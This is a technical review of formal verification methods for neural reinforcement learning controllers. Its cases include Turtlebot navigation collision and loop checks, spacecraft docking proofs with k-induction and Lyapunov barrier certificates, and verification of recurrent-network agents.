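Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. DDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Reinforce and PPO learn a probability for each action, and PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update. All 780 policies succeeded in at least 96% of their attempts in training. For verification, each policy takes the action with the highest output.

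Each policy had six queries, so Marabou had 4,680 to solve in total. The table shows how many of the 260 policies for each algorithm had a violation.

| Check | Network copies | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Left collision | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Right collision | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one kind of collision | | 260 | 256 | 236 |
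| Alternating loop | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Left cycle | 12 | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Right cycle | 12 | 56 | 120 | 30 |

In total, 752 policies, or 96%, could collide with an obstacle that they had detected and could have avoided. Only 28 passed all three collision checks, and only two of those, both trained with PPO, also passed the loop checks.

Collision queries usually took seconds, and queries about alternating loops took minutes. Queries about full cycles often took hours, and about 450 of them reached the experiment's 12-hour limit without an answer. These were 9.6% of all the queries and more than a quarter of those with 12 copies. Most of them concerned DDQN policies, so the table may understate how many DDQN policies could enter a full cycle. Among the queries that finished, Marabou found a cycle in 45% of those for DDQN, 31% for Reinforce and 12% for PPO.

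PPO was not better on every measure, since more of its policies than Reinforce's could get into an alternating loop. Reinforce's policies had 120 right cycles and only five left ones, although the task has no preferred side. A habit of turning right would explain both this imbalance and the lower number of alternating loops, because a robot that only turns right can go all the way round but cannot alternate between left and right.

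The loops might matter less for Reinforce and PPO policies that choose their actions at random, as they do in training. If moving forward has even a small probability in each state, the robot will eventually leave the loop. Random actions weaken the proofs about collisions, as they did for Pensieve.

The reward may explain why so many loops remain after training. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained similar robots with a reward that subtracts 1 for a collision and 0.001 for each time step, and adds a bonus for getting closer to the target. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a robot would have to turn on the spot for 1,000 time steps to lose as much reward as in one collision. In a simpler grid world, their agents never collided and reached the target in 91% to 95% of runs, with all the remaining runs ending in infinite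 loops.

### Finding overly cautious policies

A robot can also avoid collisions by staying far from everything, but this makes its routes longer and uses more energy. To measure how cautious a policy is, Amir, Corsi and colleagues used the verifier to check whether the policy ever moves forward in situations where doing so is safe. They then used binary search to find the shortest distance to the obstacle ahead at which the policy would still move forward. Each query needs only one copy of the network, as in the searches for Aurora's invariants A and B.

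One policy would move forward with an obstacle 0.42 meters ahead, while a more cautious one needed 0.88 meters. The cautious policy turns away from gaps the robot could easily get through. The two policies may still earn similar training rewards if most arenas have plenty of space.

However, the measure describes only a policy's boldest decision. A policy would still count as bold if it moved forward at 0.42 meters for one unusual combination of readings but refused to move at 0.8 meters for almost all others. To check that a policy is reliably bold, an engineer would have to reverse the query and search for a safe situation in which the policy refuses to move.

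### Gradient attacks and the physical robot

A gradient attack searches for violations with less computation than verification. It starts from an input and repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that most increases the score of the unwanted action. Amir, Corsi and colleagues tried gradient attacks on their policies and found the attacks inferior to verification. An attack can stop at an input where no small change raises the score, even though a violation exists elsewhere, and it can never return UNSAT.

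That is a serious weakness in a filter, because every missed violation leaves a faulty policy in the pool. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) compared gradient searches with verification within a different selection method. The gradient searches often returned values that were too low, and in most cases the method then kept policies that performed poorly on unfamiliar inputs. The same method had removed those policies when it used a verifier. A quick attack could still save time as a first pass, because a policy with a confirmed counterexample needs no further queries.

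Amir, Corsi and colleagues also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones their method had flagged were flawed. Their brief account of these trials shows that the counterexamples are not just artifacts of the model, but does not establish how often a flagged policy would fail in ordinary use.

### Is it sound to choose a policy this way?

When an engineer picks the best of 780 policies by test score, the winner probably scored well partly by luck and will do worse in the next test. An UNSAT answer, however, is a proof about one fixed network, so it holds no matter how many candidates the engineer trained.

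A policy can still pass by luck, because the collision queries cover only isolated obstacles and its mistakes may fall just outside them. The more candidates there are, the more likely one is to pass this way. Corsi and colleagues found that policies that differed only in their random starting weights made mistakes in different parts of the input space, and that these parts moved during the last stages of training. A proof for one policy is therefore weak evidence about another from the same training setup, or about the same policy after a little more training. An engineer could test the two remaining policies further by widening the input ranges and adding queries for corners and narrow passages.

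Selecting the policies that pass verification also keeps any that the verifier passed by mistake. Only two of the 780 policies passed, so even one wrong UNSAT answer could add a faulty policy to that group. Rerunning a few queries with a second verifier would help catch such errors and take little effort. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems: Artifact* (2022) makes the code and trained policies public, so others could run this check on the two that passed.

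Verification can also reject too many policies, since one odd situation is enough for a SAT answer. For five navigation policies trained with PPO, Corsi and colleagues found that between 0.8% and 2.8% of the input space covered by their requirements led to violations. These policies collided 1% to 2% of the time in ordinary simulated runs, but 17% to 23% of the time in runs that started near a violation. When the other policies started near the first policy's violations, they still collided only 1% to 3% of the time.

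These numbers are a reason to take the counterexamples seriously, since a robot that gets near one is in real danger. When no policy passes every check, engineers can also use them to rank policies by the size of the region where each one fails. Measuring that region exactly is slow. Marzari and colleagues report 6,352 seconds for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, while an approximate method found about 91% of the region in 13 seconds. Instead of discarding a policy, an engineer could retrain it or override its actions in dangerous regions, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes for a similar robot.

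Another way to select policies needs no written requirements. Amir, Maayan and colleagues assume that good policies tend to resemble each other, while bad ones are bad in different ways. For each pair of policies, a verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs on any input in a chosen range. The method then repeatedly removes the quarter of the policies that disagree most with the others. Out of 16 Aurora agents that had all done well in training, nine did badly on links with extreme packet loss. The method removed all nine and kept the agent that did best. The verifier proves only how much the policies disagree, so the method doesn't show that any of them is safe, and it can miss a mistake that the policies share. It could complement the Turtlebot checks, which find only the mistakes someone thought to write down.

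### The cost of checking every candidate

The unanswered queries alone used about 5,400 hours of computing time, at 12 hours each. Someone who only wanted a good policy could have avoided much of this by running the collision queries first, which would have left 28 candidates and reduced the number of queries with 12 copies from 1,560 to 56. Amir, Corsi and colleagues needed results for all the policies because they also wanted to compare the three training algorithms.

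One-step checks have become faster since then. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on several small control tasks and found that tools based on bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, answered large numbers of queries faster than exact solvers. They could not make a similar comparison for multi-step queries because no standard benchmarks exist.

Verification queries take longer on larger networks, and fewer of these networks may pass. In the 2024 experiments, the average share of violating inputs was 1.7% for navigation policies with two layers of 32 units and 4.6% for those with six layers of 256.

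The loop queries also depend on the robot's simple movements. The robot in the 2024 study has 15 lidar beams about 13 degrees apart, and its policy sets continuous speeds for driving and turning. If it turned 7 degrees, its beams would point between their old directions, so the readings would no longer shift by whole places. The robot could also turn while driving forward, so a query about a single network call would have to cover collisions along a curve.

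## Spacecraft docking with k-induction and learned certificates

The next state of a spacecraft approaching another in orbit is easier to predict than the Turtlebot's next lidar readings, because equations of motion determine it almost exactly. The spacecraft's policy, however, sets continuous thrusts instead of picking one of three moves. Researchers from Stanford, the Hebrew University, GE Aerospace Research, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere verified a docking policy in two ways. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) redesigned the policy so that k-induction could verify part of the task. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), much the same group verified the whole task for short distances by training a second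 network alongside the policy.

### The docking task

The target spacecraft, or *chief*, stays at the origin, and the policy steers the *deputy* in a plane. The state is the deputy's position (x, y) and velocity (vₓ, v_y). The policy outputs two thrusts, Fₓ and F_y, each between −1 and 1 newton. The motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two craft in nearby orbits:

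$$\dot v_x = 2n\,v_y + 3n^2x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \dot v_y = -2n\,v_x + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

The deputy's mass m is 12 kilograms, and n is 0.001027 radians per second, which corresponds to an orbit of about 102 minutes. Within 10 meters of the chief, the orbital terms (those with n) hardly matter, because they change the velocity by less than 0.0005 meters per second every second, while full thrust changes it by 0.083.

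For a fixed time step, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrusts, so the transition relation is a handful of linear equations. (*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses the same mass and orbit, sets the step to one second.)

The deputy has to come within 0.5 meters of the chief. To keep the constraints linear, the verified goal is a square with sides of 0.7 meters, which just fits inside that circle. On the way, the deputy must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

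$$\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\;\le\;0.2+2n\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$$

This allows a speed of 0.22 meters per second at 10 meters from the chief and 0.20 at the chief. Marabou cannot handle the square roots in vector lengths, so Mandal and colleagues approximated each length by projecting the vector onto 400 evenly spaced directions and taking the largest value. A small correction factor keeps the error, about 0.003%, conservative.

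### Designing a policy that k-induction can handle

The benchmark's original policy has two hidden layers of 256 units. Verifying it took a long time, and in many regions Mandal and colleagues found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts about 0.7 meters from the chief, almost at rest, and moves steadily away for many steps before it turns around. The deputy may still dock successfully after this, but such behavior rules out any proof that relies on progress within a few steps.

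They therefore changed the policy and its training:

- **Size.** Each hidden layer has 20 ReLUs instead of 256 tanh units.
- **Inputs.** The policy no longer receives its speed or the current speed limit, both of which are nonlinear functions of the state. Only the four state variables remain.
- **Distances.** Training starts within 5 meters of the chief instead of 150. The deputy must get within 0.25 meters to count as docked, which leaves a margin for the larger goal used in verification.
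- **Reward.** The reward for approaching depends on d = |x| + |y|, the Manhattan distance, because a verifier can represent it exactly with ReLUs.

The new distance reward for one step is Φ(dₜ) − Φ(dₜ₋₁), where

$$\Phi(d) = 2\cdot 2^{-d/5} + 2\cdot 2^{-d/0.5}$$

Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up over a run to the difference between the last Φ and the first, so a detour earns nothing extra. The second term is worth 2 points in total, and the deputy earns about 94% of that in the last two meters. After retraining, the deputy flew almost straight to the chief from the starting point of the earlier counterexample.

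### What k-induction proved

The simplest route to a liveness proof would be to show that d always falls within k steps. A deputy that starts out drifting away from the chief cannot manage this, because it has to brake first. Mandal and colleagues chose a weaker property. With s = |vₓ| + |v_y| as a measure of speed, it requires that after k steps

$$d_k < d_0-\varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad s_k < s_0-\varepsilon$$

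If this holds from every state, the deputy must move closer at some point. Otherwise s would keep dropping by more than ε and become negative after at most s₀/ε drops.

Each query starts from an arbitrary state, as in the k-induction queries for Aurora, and contains k copies of the policy. On each axis, Mandal and colleagues covered positions up to 25 meters from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 meters per second. They split this space whenever Marabou ran out of time, and ended up with 71 regions. Marabou returned UNSAT for all of them, with k ranging from 1 to 12 and a median of 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds, while the slowest took 72 minutes. The regions near the chief were the hardest.

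Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove docking. A deputy could satisfy the property by alternating between coming closer while speeding up and drifting away while slowing down. To rule this out, they would also have to prove that a deputy moving toward the chief gets closer by some fixed amount within k steps, which they left to future work. The paper's abstract therefore slightly overstates the result when it mentions liveness guarantees.

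The proof also has smaller gaps. It applies the property repeatedly along a run without showing that the run stays within the verified space, and a velocity of 0.21 is already outside that space. A deputy at rest at the origin cannot reduce either d or s, so the queries must exclude at least that point and presumably the rest of the docking region. The proof also doesn't cover the speed limit.

### Why the reachability attempts failed

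The same paper describes several attempts to enclose the deputy's motion in sets of states. One method starts with the initial states, computes a set containing everything reachable in k steps, and repeats this until the whole set lies inside the docking square. Each set includes some states that the deputy cannot reach, and these carry over into the next calculation. Mandal and colleagues never found a sequence of sets that ended inside the square. Working backward from the square didn't help either, because it was hard to compute a large enough set of states that all lead into it.

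They also divided positions and velocities into a grid of cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. If the graph had no cycles and no path out of the grid, every run would have to end in the docking region. Instead they found cycles, which got longer as they made the cells smaller, and every cell had a path out of the grid.

Many of these paths are spurious. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C may depend on different states in B, so the deputy can enter B in a state from which it cannot reach C. In one such path, the deputy approaches the chief through three cells and then starts to move away, although no single run does this. The problem was worst at velocities near zero, where a tiny difference determines which way the deputy drifts.

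*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the forward and backward methods. It computes forward sets for most of the run and backward sets for the last few steps. The proof succeeds if the forward set fits inside the backward set, which can be much larger than the goal itself. For a car benchmark with 50 steps, they used 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps. They did not try the docking task, and the amount of computation still grows with the number of steps.

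### Safe arrival from one-step conditions

Obeying the speed limit was harder than docking. Mandal and colleagues trained policies of several sizes and simulated 4,000 runs with each. Nearly all the sizes docked almost every time, but the share of safe runs varied widely, from 5% with two layers of 32 units to 100% with layers of 64 and 92% with layers of 200. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so unrolling whole runs was unrealistic.

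They turned to certificates, an old idea from control theory. A *Lyapunov function* acts like a measure of energy that keeps falling until the system settles. A *barrier function* is above some threshold in every unsafe state, and the system never crosses that threshold. A Lyapunov barrier certificate combines the two in one function V of the state. For some α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} I(x) &\Rightarrow V(x)\le\beta\\ B(x) &\Rightarrow V(x)\ge\alpha\\ \neg G(x)\wedge V(x)\le\beta\wedge T(x,x') &\Rightarrow V(x)-V(x')\ge\varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

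V is low on initial states and high on bad states, and it falls by at least ε at every step until the deputy reaches a good state. V must also have a lower bound, ψ.

The certificate guarantees that a run reaches a good state without entering a bad one on the way. A run starts with V at most β, and each step lowers V by at least ε until the run reaches a good state, so V never rises above β before then. Bad states have V at least α, which is greater than β, so the run cannot enter one. After t steps without a good state, V is at most β − tε. Since V cannot be less than ψ, the run can take at most (β − ψ)/ε steps without reaching a good state.

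Up to that point, the condition V(x) ≤ β is an inductive invariant. The steady decrease in V also establishes liveness, which an invariant alone cannot do.

Each of the three conditions involves at most one transition, so the largest query contains one copy of the policy and two copies of the certificate, one for V(x) and one for V(x′). The policy has 40 ReLUs and each copy of the certificate has 60, so the query has 160, plus a few for the thrust limits and the speed constraint. This number is the same whether docking takes 50 steps or 5,000, whereas unrolling the policy for 50 steps would take 2,000 ReLUs.

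### Training the certificate and the policy together

Mandal and colleagues first trained a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained it further together with the certificate, on sampled states, with a loss that measures how far each sample is from satisfying the conditions. For the falling condition, the loss at a state x is essentially

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\varepsilon+\delta+V(x')-V(x)\big)$$

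where δ is a small extra margin. A loss of zero covers only the samples, so Marabou then searches for violations anywhere else. If it finds one, they add several nearby states to the training data and train again. The loop ends when Marabou finds no violation or when 12 hours have passed.

In these experiments, the deputy starts at rest in a square around the chief. A state is bad if the deputy exceeds the speed limit or is outside a second square whose sides are one meter further out.

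Plain certificates of this kind were very hard to train. One reason can be seen in the toy agent, where the natural candidate V(x) = x, with β = 2 (the highest initial state) and α = 5 (the lowest bad state), fails because no fixed ε works. The agent can go from 1.501 to 1.5, the edge of its good states, which lowers V by only 0.001, and states closer to 1.5 give smaller drops.

*Filtering* solves this by hard-coding V where the right value is obvious. Mandal and colleagues set V to −10 on all good states and 1.2 on all bad ones, with β = 1 and α just above 1. In the toy example, a value of −10 on good states makes every drop at least 11.5. The condition on bad states holds by construction, so Marabou doesn't need to check it. For the falling condition, Marabou checks that each step avoids the bad states and either reaches a good state or lowers V by ε.

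Even with filtering, the loop never succeeded for start squares reaching 4 meters or more from the chief. *Composition* divides the task into stages. The innermost policy and certificate handle a small start square. The next pair handles a larger one, but only has to bring the deputy to a state where the inner certificate is at most β. The inner policy then takes over, and its guarantee applies because the proof of safe arrival works from any such state. The smaller start square would be a poor goal because its states are all at rest, while an arriving deputy is moving.

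The table shows how many of five training runs produced a verified certificate. For composition, the count covers runs of the last stage, and the time given is the shortest total.

| Start square reaches | Plain | Filtered | Filtered and composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter | 1 | 5 | not needed |
| 2 meters | 0 | 5 | not needed |
| 3 meters | 0 | 2 | 5 (2.4 hours) |
| 4 meters | 0 | 0 | 5 (1.6 hours) |
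| 5 meters | 0 | 0 | 5 (1.8 hours) |
| 11 meters | not tried | not tried | 5 (5.7 hours) |

The 11-meter result used five stages, reaching 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 meters. Its reported time is somewhat low because it counts only the fastest of the five runs at each earlier stage. Composition also makes the queries larger, since each stage's goal depends on the previous stage's certificate. Mandal and colleagues limited this growth by leaving out all certificates before that one.

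### What a certificate costs

This method requires finding a certificate V, and a failed search doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. A counterexample to one of the conditions refutes only that V. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU neural barrier certificate to be correct. A solver can use it to reject an incorrect certificate with certainty, but the policy may still be safe.

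In principle, a certificate exists for every deterministic policy under which the deputy always arrives safely within some number of steps N. Let V be the number of steps left before arrival, and set it to N + 1 for every state from which the deputy does not arrive safely within N steps. Then β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1 satisfy all three conditions. But this function may have far too many jumps and changes in slope for a network with 60 ReLUs to represent. Marzari and colleagues write that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

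The loop avoids some of this difficulty by changing the policy as well as the certificate. An engineer who must verify an existing policy without retraining it, as in the Aurora and Pensieve studies, could adjust only the certificate.

The guaranteed arrival time can also be useless in practice. Mandal and colleagues used an ε of 10⁻⁷. If V were never below 0 outside the docking region, the bound (β − ψ)/ε would be 10 million steps. At one second per step, that is about 116 days for a maneuver that usually takes about a minute. This ε is also close to the gap between neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so rounding errors in the verifier could matter.

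In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) later trained certificates for the same docking task with a much larger margin, an ε of 0.01, which would reduce the bound to 100 steps on the same assumption. Their main concern was the need for an accurate model, since the proof of safe arrival relies on equations of motion that a real spacecraft will not follow exactly.

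Wang and colleagues therefore require V to fall for every next state within a distance δ of the predicted one. One way to achieve this is to limit how steeply V changes. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance and falls by ε at the predicted state, it still falls at any state less than ε/L away. They penalized steepness in the training loss and used Marabou to find the largest δ for which the conditions held.

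An ordinary docking certificate tolerated errors of up to 0.0094 in each state variable at every step, and the best of the new ones tolerated 0.0172. The larger figure is about 1.7 centimeters in position and 1.7 centimeters per second in velocity, and that velocity is roughly a fifth of what full thrust adds in one second. In simulations with worst-case errors of up to 0.03, the deputy docked safely in 41% of runs with ordinary training and in every run with the steepness penalty. Random errors of up to 0.05 caused no failures with either kind of training. The guarantee does not cover faulty sensors, which would make the policy choose its thrust for the wrong state.

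Distance is also still a limit. The verified starting positions reach 11 meters along each axis, while the original benchmark starts up to 150 meters away. Better training methods may help, judging by results on a different system, a simulated quadrotor. There, the method in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made verification more than 11 times faster than a counterexample loop did and enlarged the region with guaranteed convergence by a factor of 164.

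Docking at close range may not need a learned policy, because its equations are linear and control engineers have standard linear controllers for such systems. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a linear controller and a quadratic certificate, and has a language model propose the numbers in both. A verifier checks each proposal, and the search favors those with a shorter certified docking time. The language model is not used during flight.

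## Agents whose policies have memory

The docking policy receives the deputy's position and velocity, which are all it needs to choose its next move. If the sensors measured only position, one reading would not show whether the deputy was approaching the chief or drifting away, but two consecutive readings would. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to combine observations from different moments. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) note in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for such an agent may even need unlimited memory.

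A window of ten intervals is enough for Aurora, but a window excludes everything older, and lengthening it adds inputs. A recurrent neural network instead keeps a summary of the whole history in a fixed number of hidden units and updates it at every step.

### A network that feeds back into itself

In its simplest form, a recurrent network computes

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1}+W_x x_t+b),\qquad y_t=W_y h_t+c,\qquad h_0=0$$

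Here x_t is the current observation, h_t is the hidden state, and y_t is the output that determines the action. Training fixes the weights W and the constants b and c. Popular variants such as LSTMs and GRUs also multiply hidden values together, which makes them harder to describe with linear constraints.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a toy network with one hidden unit and all weights equal to 1:

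$$v(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v(t-1)+x(t)\big),\qquad v(0)=0$$

The unit keeps a running total, v, that never drops below zero, so the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. An input of −1 produces 1 here but would produce 0 if it came first, so a query about one call of the network must also specify the value of v before the call.

Unrolling the toy network for two steps removes the feedback:

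$$v(1)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x(1)),\qquad v(2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v(1)+x(2)\big)$$

This is an ordinary feedforward network with two inputs and two layers. The first layer computes v(1) and passes x(2) through unchanged, and the second adds them. The unit that passes x(2) through must not apply a ReLU, or a negative x(2) would become 0. Suppose both inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the query is whether v(2) can reach 7. Since v(1) and x(2) are each at most 3, v(2) is at most 6, and the answer is UNSAT.

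In the unrolled queries for Aurora and the Turtlebot, only the environment connected one copy of the policy to the next. A recurrent agent adds a second connection, because each copy also passes its hidden state to the next.

### RNSVerify

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks, or agents that use them, when they wrote *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). In their model, the environment has a state s, and the agent receives an observation o(s) that may omit part of s. The policy maps the sequence of observations so far to an action, and that action and s determine the next state. Apart from its initial state, nothing in the environment is random or unknown. The user must express or approximate the observation function and the transitions with linear constraints.

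The RNSVerify tool checks two kinds of requirement. The first is that a condition C holds after exactly n steps. The second is that C₂ holds within n steps and C₁ holds until then, which combines bounded liveness with safety. For example, a robot must reach its charger within ten steps, and its battery must last until it does. In both, n is the number of transitions, so n = 8 covers nine states.

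Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of unrolling the network. *Input on start* multiplies every observation by W_x in the first layer and stores the results until they are used. *Input on demand* passes the raw observations along and multiplies each one at its own time step. Both give the same output, but in their experiment an observation has two numbers and the hidden state has 16, so each waiting observation takes up 16 values with input on start and two with input on demand.

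RNSVerify then turns the query into a mixed-integer linear program, as in the Pensieve study by Dethise and colleagues. In a standard encoding, a ReLU whose sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 becomes

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,\delta,\quad y\le z-l(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}$$

With δ = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0.

In the experiment, an agent had to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum started upright or leaning up to π/64 radians to the right, possibly moving further right. After n steps, it must lean no more than ε to the left. At n = 8, input on start produced 11,130 variables and took between 4 and 12 minutes, while input on demand produced 4,970 and took 0.7 seconds. Input on demand was faster in every case from n = 4 on.

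For n = 3 and ε = π/70, RNSVerify found a run in which the pendulum starts perfectly upright and at rest. The agent pushes left three times in a row, although the pendulum is already falling that way.

The short times at n = 8 are weak evidence of efficiency, because the solver may have stopped at the first counterexample. With the loosest limit, π/10, input on demand took 10, 14 and 32 seconds for n = 5, 6 and 7, but 0.7 seconds for n = 8, which suggests that the answer changed from UNSAT to SAT. A pendulum that the agent keeps pushing over will eventually exceed any of the limits.

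The agent also didn't need memory, because it observed both the angle and the angular velocity, which completely describe a pendulum's state. RNSVerify checked a ReLU network that only approximates the pendulum's motion, so an UNSAT answer doesn't necessarily apply to the real pendulum.

### Carrying the hidden state forward

RNSVerify adds a new unrolling to the query for every decision. The first decision needs one copy of the recurrent layer, the second needs two, and so on. Ten decisions therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies. Most of these are redundant, since the tenth unrolling repeats everything in the ninth.

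Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed this repetition. Their query represents the hidden state after each step with variables and computes the next hidden state from them, so ten decisions need only ten copies. They also allowed several recurrent layers and an environment that can respond to an action in more than one way.

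In effect, the state of the transition system becomes a pair (s, h) of environment state and hidden state. The BMC formulas work as before, except that a loop has to return to the same s and the same h.

The 2023 paper has no experiments. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti timed both methods and a new one on a simulated lunar lander in wind (*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, 2025). The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the requirement limited the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The table shows the range of times for three limits.

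| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | over 10,000 s | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

At five steps, carrying the hidden state forward makes the query about 100 times faster. The newest method first computes bounds for every unit at every step, then uses them to fix the phase of as many ReLUs as possible before the solver starts. At ten steps, it is about four times faster than the 2023 method. It achieves the order-of-magnitude speedup mentioned in the abstract only on some of the shortest queries.

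### Proofs for runs of any length

Hosseini and Lomuscio also gave the first algorithm for proving that a recurrent agent satisfies a condition C forever. The history gets longer at every step, so no single unrolling covers histories of every length. Their algorithm replaces the history with a set of hidden values that is valid for any length.

For example, suppose the toy network instead used the update v′ = ReLU(v/2 + x), with x between 0 and 1. If v is between 0 and 2, then v′ is too. Since v starts at 0, it stays in that range however long the history gets, so a verifier can consider every value in the range at once.

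From such a set, the algorithm derives A, the set of all actions the agent could take after any sequence of observations from states in C. It then checks a single transition:

$$\tau(C,A)\subseteq C$$

where τ(C, A) contains every environment state that can follow a state in C after an action in A. If the agent starts in C and this check succeeds, it can never leave.

A failed check is inconclusive because the formula, as written, pairs every state in C with every action in A, including actions the agent would never take in that state. Suppose a cart must stay between −1 and 1. A sensible agent pushes the cart left when it is near 1 and right when it is near −1, so A contains both pushes. The check fails because a push to the right at 1 would take the cart out of C.

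Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by building invariants from pairs (s, h), which preserve the connection between the agent's situation and its memory. One method starts with the initial pairs and adds every pair that can follow until no new ones appear. Another starts with all conceivable pairs and applies the transition repeatedly until every remaining pair satisfies the requirement. The first few steps then need a separate check. They proved that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

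Their methods did settle some cases. For a cart with a pole balanced on it, they proved within 12 seconds that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole up forever. For a policy with a single layer of 32 units, they proved the strictest limit on the pole's angle in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser ones. The proof of the strictest limit also covers the looser ones, since a pole that never leans past π/40 never leans past π/10 either.

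Fixed ranges are not always available. With the original weight of 1, an input of 1 at every step makes v grow without limit, so Jacoby and colleagues use bounds that grow with time.

### Which hidden states can occur?

Marzari and colleagues point out a difficulty that affects all these methods. Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and a verifier has to decide whether any history could make it drive forward. Checking one network call would be enough, as it was for the Turtlebot's collisions, if the verifier could let the hidden state take any value. The Turtlebot's lidar readings could reasonably be treated this way because almost any combination of them is possible. But the network computes the hidden values, and most combinations of them may never occur.

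A policy might have two hidden units that both store the same running total, between 0 and 2. The robot drives forward only if the first exceeds the second by more than 1, which never happens. A verifier that tracks only the two ranges would include the pair (2, 0) and report a collision.

Loose bounds also get worse over time, because the network feeds them back into itself. Hosseini and colleagues give the example

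$$z(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+z(t-1)\big)$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1 and z(0) = 0. The first inner ReLU can be as high as 1 and the second as low as 0, so simple bounds let z rise by 1 at every step and reach 3 after three. In fact x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂, so z stays at 0 forever. If the requirement is that z never exceeds 2, the bounds suggest a violation at the third step that no input can produce. The exact integer program proves that there is none.

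Many fast verifiers bound a ReLU from above with a straight line. If the ReLU's input can range from −1 to 1, that line allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0, and the hidden state carries the excess into every later step. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces this error by splitting selected ReLUs into their two phases. Lin and Hong rank the uncertain ReLUs by their influence on the result and split the earlier ones first, since a tighter bound at step 1 also tightens the bounds at later steps. They tested this on classifiers, where every small change to the input counts as possible. An agent can't reach some hidden states because its environment never produces the observations that lead to them, and splitting ReLUs does not rule those states out.

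### Learning which histories are real

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, verified policies probabilistically instead of seeking absolute proofs. During training, they recorded which hidden states the policy had in each situation. They used these records to train a classifier to predict whether a given hidden state can occur in a given situation. To verify the policy, they drew hidden states at random, kept those the classifier accepted, and counted how often the policy then picked a bad action.

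They tested this in grid worlds where the agent sees only the neighboring cells and must avoid obstacles. In a 4 × 4 grid, 23.87% of a million random hidden states led to a violation. The classifier kept about 127,000 of the million, and 1.42% of those led to a violation. A much slower calculation with the exact set of feasible hidden states gave 1.44%. By these figures, more than 99% of the violations in the unfiltered sample were spurious.

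The result is an estimate with a margin of error, not an UNSAT answer. In a 16 × 16 grid, the estimate was 0.79% with a stated margin of 2.61 percentage points, which is compatible with no violations. Even that margin may be too narrow, because the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of its test cases and accepted only about 13% of the random hidden states. If it made errors at the same rate on the random states, up to an eighth of the states it accepted could be infeasible.

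Hudák and colleagues instead replace the network after training. They run the recurrent policy many times and fit a *finite-state controller* to its behavior. The controller has a few memory nodes and a table that gives the probabilities of each action and each next node for every combination of node and observation. Given a finite model of the environment, a model checker can examine every reachable combination of environment state and node, so it never considers infeasible memories. Unlike whiRL, this method can also handle random action choices.

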